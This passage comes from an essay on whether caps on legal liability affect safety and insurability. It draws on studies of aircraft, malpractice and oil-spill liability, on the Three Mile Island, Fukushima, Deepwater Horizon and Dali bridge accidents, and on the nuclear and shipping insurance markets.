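Helland and Tabarrok's model shows why this result does not extend to bystanders. Suppose an accident costs L, and the aircraft's maker pays a share s of it while the owner bears the rest, (1 − s)L. A lower s gives the owner more reason to prevent accidents and the maker less, so the overall effect could go either way. The 1994 law affected aircraft that had already been built, so only the owners could respond to it. A cap on liability to bystanders has the reverse effect, because it weakens the operator's incentive and bystanders can do little to make up for it. A farmer downwind of a reactor, for example, can do almost nothing to prevent a meltdown, even if she bears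 more of the loss.

The study also does not show whether makers designed new aircraft less carefully after 1994. They remained liable for the first 18 years of an aircraft's life, so they still had most of their previous incentive to take care.

Liability can also make products more dangerous by raising the price of new ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also encouraged people to build their own aircraft, which crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales came from liability, since a deep recession in the early 1980s must have hurt sales too.

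This is the best evidence here for caps. It applies where a new product replaces a more dangerous one and the new product's price determines how quickly people switch. The coal-pollution argument for capping nuclear liability is similar, but it does not suggest that a cap makes reactors themselves safer.

### Caps on malpractice damages

Researchers have studied liability limits far more in medical malpractice than in any of the industries above. American states have capped damages for pain and suffering at different times, and courts have struck some down. Researchers can therefore use millions of cases to compare patients in states that changed their laws with patients in states that did not.

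Using American birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod (2006) found in *First Do No Harm?* that caps on damages for pain and suffering increased preventable complications of labour and delivery by about 6% and caesarean sections by about 5%. Caps had no detectable effect on newborns' health scores. The rise in caesareans is surprising if doctors perform them mainly to avoid being sued. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors performed more caesareans when they had less to fear from a lawsuit because caesareans pay about twice as much as normal deliveries and take less time.

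Currie and MacLeod checked their result by looking at complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as a breech birth, and found that caps did not affect them. Most of the laws covered injuries of all kinds, so problems in maternity wards are unlikely to have prompted them. But states often passed caps together with other reforms that had the opposite effect, and the estimate for caps depends on separating the effects correctly.

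Currie and MacLeod attribute these doctors' response to the time, stress and harm to reputation that a lawsuit brings, not to the damages themselves. Insurers almost always paid the whole claim, and they based premiums on a doctor's specialty and area rather than the doctor's own record. A cap makes a doctor less likely to be sued because it reduces what a patient can win, which makes lawyers less willing to take the case.

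Hospital records show a similar pattern. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on pain and suffering damages were associated with more preventable injuries to hospital patients. They compared five states that adopted caps in the early 2000s with states that did not change their laws, according to an abstract reproduced in a Public Citizen blog post on malpractice caps. They measured safety using a standard set of indicators developed by a federal health agency.

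Most other studies have found no harm to patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), funded by a hospital association, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally reduced the amount of treatment without making patients worse off. For care other than childbirth, two results showed fewer deaths or injuries after caps, two showed more, and several showed no clear change. Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries but no detectable change in deaths.

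When a study finds no clear change, it may be because caps had no effect or because the study was too imprecise to detect one. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge this problem and also note that most studies treat a cap as either present or absent, regardless of its size, and that few use recent methods for analyzing laws that take effect at different times. The research makes a large effect on patients' survival unlikely, but a modest increase in less serious injuries remains possible.

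Military hospitals have something close to a cap of zero, because active-duty patients cannot sue over their treatment. Two studies by Frakes and Gruber, reviewed by Courtemanche and Garuccio, found that doctors ordered fewer tests for these patients and performed more caesareans, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. Doctors evidently kept taking care without the threat of a lawsuit, as half the students in the Jena experiment did when they had no liability. Liability may matter more where care is already poor. Another study in the review, by Frakes and Jena, found that stricter malpractice standards reduced injuries to mothers in areas with low-quality care but had no detectable effect elsewhere.

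Evidence on accidents of all kinds gives caps more support. Between 1981 and 2000, American states that capped damages for pain and suffering had fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic. By one estimate, the states' liability reforms as a whole prevented about 24,000 deaths over the period. Lower liability may have made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and people may have taken more precautions because they could recover less in damages. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits the evidence from small aircraft. But accidental deaths include many falls, drownings and poisonings that would never have led to a lawsuit, and states that passed these reforms may have differed in other ways that affected their death rates.

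### Rare disasters and everyday harms

Of the harms in these studies, oil spills are the most like a nuclear accident, because a single spill can cost billions of dollars. But most of the spills counted in the tanker research are much smaller. Homan and Steiner included any spill over 10,000 gallons, less than a thousandth of what the *Exxon Valdez* lost. At Exxon's cost per gallon, the owner of a 50,000-ton tanker would have reached the old $7.5 million limit after spilling about 32,000 gallons. The owner already bore the full cost of smaller spills, so raising the limit gave it no new reason to prevent them, although measures against large spills may have prevented some of them anyway.

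Studies of this kind cannot directly measure how a cap affects the rarest disasters. To reliably detect even a halving of the accident rate, researchers would need about 50 accidents under the old rule to compare with those under the new one. With 95 reactors, each facing the 0.03% annual risk that Dubin and Rothwell assumed, 50 accidents would take about 1,700 years to occur.

A better approach is to measure what firms do before an accident. Brooks looked at who was carrying the oil, and Akey and Appel found that pollution rose, so neither study had to wait for a disaster. Their results and Boomhower's are the most relevant to catastrophes, even though the Texas wells and toxic emissions did much less harm, because they concern firms that could cause more damage than they would have to pay for, as a reactor owner with a liability cap could.

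The research on doctors and small aircraft is relevant mainly to frequent, smaller harms. Pilots could protect themselves, but people living near a reactor cannot. Doctors responded because caps made lawsuits less likely, and lawsuits against doctors are common. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, 31% of American physicians have faced one. A cap on nuclear liability would not make lawsuits less likely, because the victims of a meltdown would sue whether the cap was $16 billion or $100 billion.

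## Major accidents under capped and uncapped liability

The worst accidents are too rare for statistical analysis, but for some of them investigators and courts have documented who paid, how much, and what the firm knew about the danger beforehand. These records cannot show how careful the firm would have been under another liability rule, because each accident happened under only one. A statutory cap did not set the final bill in any of the four accidents below.

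| Accident | Cap on liability | Known payments | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $560 million | About $71 million on public claims, including legal costs; about $1 billion for cleanup | Insurers paid the public; the owner, its customers and others paid for the cleanup |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None | Over ¥11 trillion to evacuees | The state advanced the money; the owner and other utilities are repaying it |
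| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $75 million for economic damage, none for cleanup | About $65 billion | Mostly BP |
| *Dali*, 2024 | About $44 million, if the owner could keep it | Over $2.3 billion, plus private settlements | Mostly reinsurers, which insure other insurers |

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve let cooling water escape from the second reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been in commercial service for three months. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so very little radiation reached the public.

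Insurers paid the living expenses of families who had left the area and later settled claims for lost income. The NRC puts their total payments at about $71 million, an eighth of the cap. Other reactor owners never had to pay a retrospective premium. The public would have received the same amount under a law with no cap.

The owner, General Public Utilities, lost far more. According to Dubin and Rothwell, it arranged $412 million of credit in June 1979 to buy replacement electricity, and state regulators did not let it raise prices to cover that electricity until May 1980. They never let it recover the interest, and they stopped it earning a return on the plant, including the undamaged first reactor, which did not restart until October 1985. The estimated cost of the cleanup alone was $1 billion, about 14 times what insurers spent on the public's claims.

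As Chief Justice Burger had predicted in *Duke Power* a year earlier, the utility suffered the largest damages. But customers absorbed some of the loss. Drawing on the company's experience, Dubin and Rothwell assumed that replacing a reactor's output would cost $510 million a year and that customers would pay 80% of it.

But the owner lost more than the public only because the containment held. If it had failed, the harm to the public could have exceeded the liability cap, while the owner's loss would have grown much less because the reactor was already wrecked.

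The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to tell operators not to shut off the cooling too soon, but the company did not pass the warning on. The Price-Anderson Act protected suppliers as well as owners, so liability to the public gave Babcock & Wilcox little reason to hurry. However, the commission describes muddled communication, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone at the company was thinking about liability.

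### Fukushima

Japan had no cap on nuclear liability when a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, was strictly liable for all the damage, but the law required it to carry only ¥120 billion of cover, about $1.5 billion at the time. By late 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association, evacuees had received over ¥11 trillion, more than 90 times the required cover. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, blames much of that bill on the government's decision to keep large areas evacuated for years.

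Tokyo Electric could not have paid the compensation on its own. *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (Ramseyer, 2012) puts its stock market value two months before the accident at ¥3.2 trillion, less than a third of what evacuees have since received. Rather than let the company go bankrupt, the government created a public corporation that advances the money for compensation. Tokyo Electric is supposed to repay the money over decades, with contributions from other nuclear utilities. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into the company in return for a majority of the votes. Shareholders lost most of their investment, but the company survived.

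Ramseyer, a scholar of Japanese law at Harvard, argued that this outcome explains why the reactors were so exposed. A corporation's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so corporate law already caps its liability at what its net assets would fetch in a forced sale. A meltdown can easily cause more damage than that. In his view, Tokyo Electric acted "rationally and not recklessly", because it kept the profits from running reactors on a dangerous coast while other people carried much of the risk.

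He rejected the company's defence that the disaster was unforeseeable. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had struck the coast to the north in 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933, and the last two had sent waves more than 28 metres up the shore in places. He called the 2011 disaster a "high-damage, high-probability event" and wrote that a similar one occurs every century.

The mechanism, which is the judgment-proof problem from the economic models, is sound, but Ramseyer's claim about probability weakens his explanation. If a disaster that could wipe out the company had a 1% chance each year, shareholders stood to lose an average of ¥32 billion a year. Tokyo Electric had estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. If the wall worked, it would have paid for itself within about three years, even for owners who cared nothing about the neighbours. Limited liability can only explain why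 a company refuses protection that costs more than its own expected loss, and on these figures the wall would have cost less.

A likelier explanation is that the managers thought the risk was much lower than 1%. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Executives asked for more research instead of building a wall. Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the estimate was reliable enough to require action. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, and in 2025 a higher court reversed the decision.

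The case of Tohoku Electric, a neighbouring company, also counts against Ramseyer's argument. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but the company had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it survived. Ramseyer's table lists Tohoku Electric's market value as ¥916 billion, so its shareholders had less than a third as much to lose as Tokyo Electric's, under the same law. On his theory, it should have taken less care. One pair of companies proves little, but the comparison suggests that the judgment of particular managers mattered a great deal.

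The argument is better at explaining why Japan built so many reactors on such coasts at all. A sea wall is cheap compared with giving up a site, and Japan has few sites that are safe from earthquakes. A plant that looks profitable to owners who bear a third of the potential harm may not be worth running if they bore all of it.

Ramseyer did not think state ownership would help. He argued that price regulation, local opposition to reactors and progressive taxes give voters incentives as poor as Tokyo Electric's.

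### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. Under the Oil Pollution Act, BP had to pay for the whole cleanup, but its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, was capped at $75 million.

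BP promised within weeks to pay all legitimate claims. In June, under pressure from the White House, it agreed to set aside $20 billion, and in October it told the court that it would not invoke the cap. By 2018 it put its total costs at about $65 billion, more than 850 times the cap.

Waiving the cap may have cost BP little. In 2014 the trial judge, Carl Barbier, found BP grossly negligent, which would have lifted the cap anyway. The cap had never applied to cleanup costs or federal fines, which made up a large part of BP's total costs. BP also had a reason to waive the cap, because it wanted to keep drilling in American waters. It could afford to do so because it was worth around $180 billion before the spill. A small operator with the same well would have gone bankrupt whether or not it waived the cap.

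The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Deep Water*, found that BP and its contractors made a series of choices that saved time but increased risk. On the day of the blowout, for example, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement meant to seal the well. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

Skipping that test saved perhaps half a day, worth around $500,000 in rig time. With a potential loss of $65 billion, skipping it made financial sense only if doing so raised the chance of a blowout by less than 1 in 130,000. It is very unlikely that anyone worked this out, and the commission found that BP had no adequate process for weighing the risks of such last-minute decisions. Greater liability makes a firm safer only if it influences the people who decide whether to run such tests.

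After the spill, Congress debated whether to raise or remove the cap. One Senate bill would have raised it to $10 billion, and in July 2010 the House voted to abolish it for offshore drilling. Opponents, including Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, argued that only the largest oil companies could carry that much liability, so smaller ones would have to leave the Gulf. The Senate passed neither proposal, and the cap has since risen only with inflation.

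Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, proposed a way to charge drillers for the harm that neither their assets nor their insurance would cover. It has two tiers:

- One company is strictly liable for each operation, up to the full value of its own resources and its insurance. It must show before it starts that it can pay a substantial amount.
- The company also pays an annual tax equal to the harm it can be expected to do beyond that amount in the coming year.

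The hypothetical plant used earlier to illustrate the economic models has a 0.2% chance each year of doing $50 billion of harm, and its uninsured owner has $10 billion. The tax would be 0.2% of the $40 billion the owner could not pay, or $80 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would cut the tax by $40 million and the owner's expected liability by $10 million. The owner would buy the measure, which costs $40 million, because it would save $50 million. The tax also makes the owner count the full expected harm when deciding whether to run the plant at all.

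The tax is difficult to administer because officials have to estimate the risk and lower the tax when a company becomes safer. If they thought the plant was half as dangerous as it was, the measure would cut the tax by only $20 million. The owner would then gain $30 million in total and would not buy the measure. Estimates of the expected harm above the American nuclear cap differ by a factor of thousands, so errors of this size are likely. Even a tax that is too low, though, gives the owner more reason to take care than no tax.

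### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

The container ship *Dali* lost power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who were repairing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) puts the cost of a new bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

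Six days after the collapse, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability under the 1851 Act. They valued the damaged ship and its freight at about $43.7 million, roughly 1% of the lowest estimate for the bridge. That week S&P Global (2024) reported that who paid would depend on whether the court upheld this limit.

No court decided the question. The Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit* reports that in October 2024 the companies agreed to pay the federal government $101.98 million for clearing the channel, almost all of the $103.08 million it had claimed. Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026, three weeks before a trial was due to start. The families of the men who died settled for undisclosed sums. The two disclosed settlements alone total 54 times the limit the companies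 had asked for.

The limit was probably vulnerable. To keep it, the owner would have had to prove that it had no "privity or knowledge" of what went wrong, and the NTSB had found problems that went beyond the crew. Two of the ship's generators drew fuel from a flushing pump, which was meant for maintenance, had no backup and did not restart after a power cut. A loose wire caused the first blackout, and the pump caused the second, as well as one in port the day before. Synergy's crews used the same arrangement on at least one other ship, and the NTSB judged the company's oversight inadequate.

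The Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* alleges that two Synergy companies and the ship's shore-based superintendent concealed the use of the pump, and that the *Dali* would have cleared the bridge with the proper pumps. Because a superintendent's knowledge counts as the owner's in death claims, proof of these allegations could have removed the owner's liability limit for those claims. The companies pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (WCBM, *Dali companies plead not guilty in criminal case*, 2026), and the trial is set for October 2027 (AP, 2026).

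Insurance, rather than the 1851 limit, seems to have capped what the companies paid. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) says the state examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not get more from them. The *Dali*'s insurer belongs to a group of shipowners' mutuals that share large claims and jointly buy reinsurance. *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*, by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, puts the insured loss above $2.8 billion, with reinsurers bearing most of it. The 1851 limit may still have helped the companies bargain, since Maryland risked getting almost nothing if it lost at trial, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much.

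Other shipowners came close to sharing the loss. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that it used up the group's main reinsurance and entered a higher layer of cover for the first time. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, and the mutuals covered the gap until it agreed. If that layer had run out, the mutuals could have charged their members, much as reactor owners would owe retrospective premiums after a nuclear accident.

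A different rule has limited the companies' liability more effectively than the 1851 Act. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, a person generally cannot recover purely financial losses from damage to somebody else's property. By 25 August 2026, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*). That day, Judge James Bredar used the 1927 rule to dismiss most of the remaining claims (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). Dockworkers who lost shifts and a sugar company that lost business will get nothing from the shipowner unless they win on appeal. Baltimore can still claim for a water main under the river, the county for its shoreline, and four cargo owners for their goods.

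The companies may also get some of their money back. Maryland plans to sue the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, because the safety board traced the loose wire to a badly placed label. Maryland will keep the first $50 million it recovers and split the rest equally with the two companies, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The companies' own suit against Hyundai failed in August 2026, when a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that it belonged elsewhere, and they have appealed.

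The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, could also have reduced the danger. The NTSB found that it had never carried out a recommended assessment of the bridge's vulnerability to a ship collision. The assessment would have shown a risk of collapse almost 30 times the accepted threshold. In theory, a low cap on shipowners' liability gives bridge owners more reason to protect their bridges, because they cannot count on compensation. The 1851 Act had given Maryland this incentive since the bridge opened in 1977, with no visible effect on the bridge's piers.

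### What the firms expected to pay

A firm chooses how much to spend on safety before an accident, so its choice depends on the liability it expects, and none of these records contains that figure. BP may have assumed before the blowout that it could owe fishermen and hotels no more than $75 million. The *Dali*'s owner may have counted on the 1851 Act, and S&P Global's report suggests that this was reasonable even after the bridge had fallen. A cap that fails in court can still have reduced care for years beforehand. But the managers of both companies may never have thought about the cap.

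Accident reports also leave out the firms that took care. If unlimited liability had led another operator to replace a pump or build a wall, there would have been no accident to investigate. The four cases include expensive failures under a cap that was never reached, no cap, a cap the company gave up and a cap it fought for. Investigators can trace an accident to a loose wire, but they cannot tell how many similar faults shipowners would have fixed under a different law.

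The same evidence of carelessness can support opposite conclusions. Synergy kept using the flushing pump although a disaster could expose it to claims in the billions. Someone who favours higher liability could say that insurance and the 1851 Act had made it less afraid of those claims. A sceptic could point out that by November 2025, after the bridge had collapsed and with billions at stake, the company still had not told its crews to stop using the pump that way, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Finds 2 Blackouts Disabled Ship That Hit Key Bridge* reports.

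## Whether caps made insurance available

Every liability policy has its own limit, so an insurer does not need a legal cap to limit its losses. If a reactor owner with a $500 million policy does $50 billion of harm, the insurer pays $500 million whether the law caps the owner's liability at $1 billion, at $16 billion or not at all. A cap limits the amount the owner could still owe after the policy has paid out. That amount matters a great deal to the owner, its lenders and its suppliers, but only indirectly to the insurer.

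If the law requires a firm to insure everything it could owe, it must also cap liability, because insurers can supply only a finite amount of cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites the nuclear precedent to argue that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. That is true if firms must insure their full liability, but legislators can require a fixed amount of insurance and leave liability above it unlimited.

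Insurers also worry about paying several times for the same accident. An insurer that sells $10 million of cover each to a reactor's owner, architect and valve maker could lose $30 million in one meltdown, so it will offer each of them less. Channelling solves this problem by sending every claim to one policy. A cap alone only partly solves it, because the three customers could still share the liability below the cap.

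### The American nuclear pools

After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, insurers began receiving inquiries about liability cover of $50 million to $100 million. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, guessed that insurers worldwide could then supply no more than $20 million for any one risk. In the spring of 1956 American insurers formed two pools, one of shareholder-owned companies and one of mutuals, which together offered $60 million. About 30% of that came from reinsurers.

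Insurers were evidently willing to organise cover before they could be sure Congress would pass a cap. Their pools took on their first customer in March 1957, six months before the Price-Anderson Act created it. But nobody can tell whether they would have kept supplying cover if the bill had failed, because Congress had been holding hearings on such a law since 1956. The pools also issued no policy to a reactor operator until September 1958, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

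In Butler's view, the companies building and supplying reactors could not risk their own assets on losses above $60 million. He did not describe the Act as something insurers needed for their own protection. Insurers had never opposed a government promise to pay for losses above that amount, he wrote, and had resisted only government competition below it.

A better test came in 1988, when Congress raised the cap about tenfold. If high liability deterred insurers, they should have offered less cover, but that year they raised their limit from $160 million to $200 million. Retrospective premiums from reactor owners funded nearly all of the increase in the cap, so insurers had little reason to object.

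| Year | Most liability cover insurers offered per site | In 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $546 million |
| 1979 | $160 million | $563 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $432 million |
| 2003 | $300 million | $417 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $450 million |

Insurers offered less coverage in 2017 than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation. The $500 million they have offered since 2024 is worth about $410 million in 2019 prices. The market has therefore lasted through six decades under a cap without growing in real terms.

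American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the successor to these pools, emphasises how stable the market has been. It raised its limit after Three Mile Island and kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price. But owners of large reactors have to buy this cover, and ANI calls that requirement essential to sustaining the cover. This guaranteed demand could explain the stability at least as well as the cap does.

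Some insurers left the market despite the cap. After the attacks of September 2001, several companies left the ANI pool because its policies covered terrorism at nuclear plants, and another left after Fukushima. ANI replaced the separate terrorism limits for each site with a single limit shared by the whole industry, until Congress agreed in 2002 to reinsure terrorism losses. ANI expects to return to a shared limit if that federal support ends.

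Reactor owners now provide some of the cover. In 2019 ANI passed 27% of the risk under each policy to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that power companies own.

The best argument for the cap in the report by Arceneaux and colleagues is about insurance, and ANI supplied much of the report's material on that subject. The report argues that without a cap, every supplier would want its own policy. Insurers would then have to divide their limited capacity among those policies and hold some back in case one accident triggered several.

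Insurers had already dealt with much of this problem in their contracts. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, written in the late 1960s, describes how they excluded nuclear accidents from almost all ordinary liability policies and made the reactor owner's policy cover anyone who might be liable. Suppliers could still buy their own policies, but these added nothing if the owner already had the maximum cover. These contracts would protect insurers from paying twice under any cap, but without a cap a supplier could still owe more than the shared policy paid. ANI's argument is therefore strongest as an explanation of why suppliers want a cap.

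### Countries with unlimited liability

Germany, Switzerland and Japan have each made reactor operators liable without limit while requiring a fixed sum of insurance or other security. Insurers have still covered these plants, which suggests that they did not need a legal cap on liability.

| Country | Operator's liability | Security required | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (last reactors closed in 2023) | Unlimited | €2.5 billion | Insurers for about €256 million, then the utilities jointly |
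| Switzerland | Unlimited | €1.2 billion | Insurers, with the state covering part |
| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion (about $1.1 billion) | Insurers, or a cash deposit |
| Canada | Capped at C$1 billion | C$1 billion | Insurers for at least half, then other security |
| United States | Capped at about $16.3 billion | $500 million a site, plus retrospective premiums | Insurers, then all reactor owners |

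Insurers covered plants in all three countries. After an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999, insurance paid ¥1 billion and the plant's parent company, Sumitomo, paid more than ten times as much, according to the World Nuclear Association. The policy limited the insurers' loss, and the unlimited liability fell on Sumitomo.

Insurers have not always been able to provide all the cover required of operators. The World Nuclear Association reports that in 2015 the government of Switzerland, which does not cap liability, took over cover for damage between 500 million and 1 billion francs, for a premium, because the international reinsurance pool could not provide it. But countries with caps have had similar trouble. Canada lets operators provide up to half of their security in forms other than insurance, and Britain allows its government to insure operators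 when the private market will not. The size of the required sum seems to cause the shortage, whether or not liability above it is capped.

Japan also had the clearest case of insurers withdrawing cover. In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima meltdowns, the country's pool of 23 insurers announced that it would not renew Tokyo Electric's cover, and the company deposited ¥120 billion in cash instead. The company's liability had already been unlimited when the pool insured it before the accident. The difference was that it now owned three melted reactors, and a cap would not have made them easier to insure.

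These countries show that insurance can exist without a cap, but not that companies will build reactors without one. Their utilities were large, and the Japanese government rescued Tokyo Electric when its liabilities came due. A small private company facing unlimited liability might buy the same policy and still decide that the remaining risk was too great.

Judging by the conditions insurers set for selling more cover, the amount of liability is not the main obstacle. According to the World Nuclear Association, they have suggested that they could provide another $10 billion to $15 billion for catastrophes at a cost of 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, that would be $8 million to $16 million a year, many times the current American premium. They would want a tighter definition of nuclear damage and would refuse to meet the requirement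 in some treaties to cover injury claims made up to 30 years after an accident. Lawmakers could grant both conditions without capping total liability.

### Shipowners' mutuals

Shipping insurers have relied on legal caps much more directly. Most ocean-going ships get liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. British owners founded the first club in 1855, more than a century after Parliament began limiting their liability, so there is no earlier period without a cap for comparison.

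The twelve main clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In the *Dali* case, the ship's club bore the first $10 million of claims, and the clubs shared the next $90 million. Reinsurance they bought together covered the next $2 billion, with another $1 billion layer above that.

If a claim used up all of these layers, a legal limit would determine how much each member had to pay. For any one claim, the clubs can demand no more than 2.5% of the ship's property limit under the original 1976 convention, whose rates were much lower than today's. For a 50,000-ton ship, that limit is

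167,000 + (29,500 × 167) + (20,000 × 125) = 7,593,500 SDRs.

The owner would therefore owe at most about 190,000 SDRs, or $266,000, for another owner's disaster. Under their rules, the clubs also generally pay no more than the owner would have owed had it used its legal right to limit liability. Until the mid-1990s, the clubs set no overall limit of their own on most claims other than those for oil pollution. They could offer practically unlimited cover partly because tonnage limits made enormous claims unlikely.

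Oil spills are a better test, because many American states set no limit on liability for them. The clubs kept insuring tankers bound for the United States but, as the basic logic predicts, they limited their cover. The limit was $500 million a spill for much of the 1990s and later rose to $1 billion.

The shipowners' insurance clubs refused to sign the guarantees that the Oil Pollution Act required as proof that a shipowner could pay. Signing would have let claimants sue the clubs directly, and the clubs would have lost most of the defences they had against their own members. Specialist companies began selling the guarantees instead, and tankers continued to call at US ports. Like nuclear insurers, the clubs objected most to rules that made their own exposure harder to control.

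### Airlines before and after September 2001

In 1992 Japanese airlines became the first to give up the Warsaw limits on passenger claims, and most large airlines followed later in the decade. Insurers continued to cover them, with a policy limit per accident in place of the legal limit per passenger. By September 2001 American Airlines and United Airlines each had about $1.5 billion of liability cover per aircraft, although the United States had never capped what an airline owed to people on the ground.

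Within a week of the September 11 attacks, insurers around the world gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for harm caused by war and terrorism to people on the ground. They then offered the cover again, limited to $50 million, for $1.25 per passenger. Lenders, aircraft lessors and some regulators required much more cover than that, so airlines risked having to ground their fleets.

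Governments filled the gap by insuring or indemnifying airlines. Congress also capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at the amount of their insurance. For terrorist acts in the following 180 days, it allowed the government to cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million and pay the rest. Within months, private insurers were again offering larger limits at much higher prices, but the American government kept selling war-risk cover until 2014.

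Unlimited liability does not explain the withdrawal well. Insurers had sold large policies under the same American law for years, and they cancelled cover at the same time in countries with different laws. They had learned that attackers could destroy several aircraft in one morning, and they could not estimate how often it might happen again. The cap that Congress set for the September attacks protected the airlines' own assets, but their insurers still owed the full amount of their policies.

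### How nuclear insurers rate and inspect plants

Even if caps did little to create insurance, insurers might have made capped industries safer. ANI sets each site's premium using the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, so premiums are higher for large reactors near cities. Because there have been so few serious accidents, ANI's underwriters rely mainly on judgment.

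The part of the premium that depends on an operator's conduct is small. In 1987, Dubin and Rothwell reported a range from a 20% discount to a 30% surcharge. In 2019, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of $987,000. If that range still applied, the safest plant would have paid about $490,000 a year less than the most dangerous one.

The refunds owners receive ten years later shrink the difference further. In 2018, policyholders got back 70% of their 2008 premiums. The refund depends on claims against the whole industry, so a careless plant gets back the same proportion as a careful one. With a 70% refund, the gap between the best and worst plants would fall to about $150,000 a year, before interest.

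In *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Lochbaum (2014) argued that these premiums do nothing to encourage equipment that limits the harm from a meltdown. His example was a filter that would trap radioactive material when operators vent a damaged reactor. NRC staff had recommended such filters after Fukushima, at a cost of about $15 million per reactor, but he wrote that installing one would not lower an owner's premium at all.

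That may be slightly too strong, since ANI does take containment into account. But the average premium at the time was $830,000, so even an owner whose premium fell to zero would have needed 18 years to recover the cost of a filter. More accurate pricing would not have helped much either, because an accident on the scale of Fukushima would use up the policy with or without the filter.

Owners do spend heavily on equipment that prevents a meltdown. Lochbaum, who had worked in the industry, described how the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency diesel generator that the NRC did not require. A reactor with a broken generator has to shut down within a few days, so the spare paid for itself by keeping the plant running. This fits the prediction that a cap discourages containment more than prevention, but two examples cannot show whether owners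 would have bought filters if their liability had been unlimited.

ANI also sends engineers to inspect plants and passes their recommendations on to owners. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) describes inspections that focused on workers' routine exposure to radiation rather than the risk of a meltdown. That focus makes sense given the insurer's claims history. Between 1957 and 2018, ANI and its predecessors paid $522 million in claims and expenses, less than a seventh of it for Three Mile Island. Most claims came from workers exposed to radiation, or from people who blamed routine releases for illness or property damage.

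Property insurers could suspend cover, which was a stronger tool than price. According to McClure, an early nuclear property policy let the insurer do this immediately if an engineer found dangerous equipment and the owner refused to take it out of service. An owner that would ignore a small discount might well respond to losing cover for its whole plant.

### The industry's mutual and its inspectors

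NEIL, the power companies' mutual insurer, could lose much more in a meltdown than ANI. It covers up to $2.75 billion of damage and cleanup at each site and also insures the companies against long shutdowns. Because the companies are its members, each shares the cost of an accident at another's plant.

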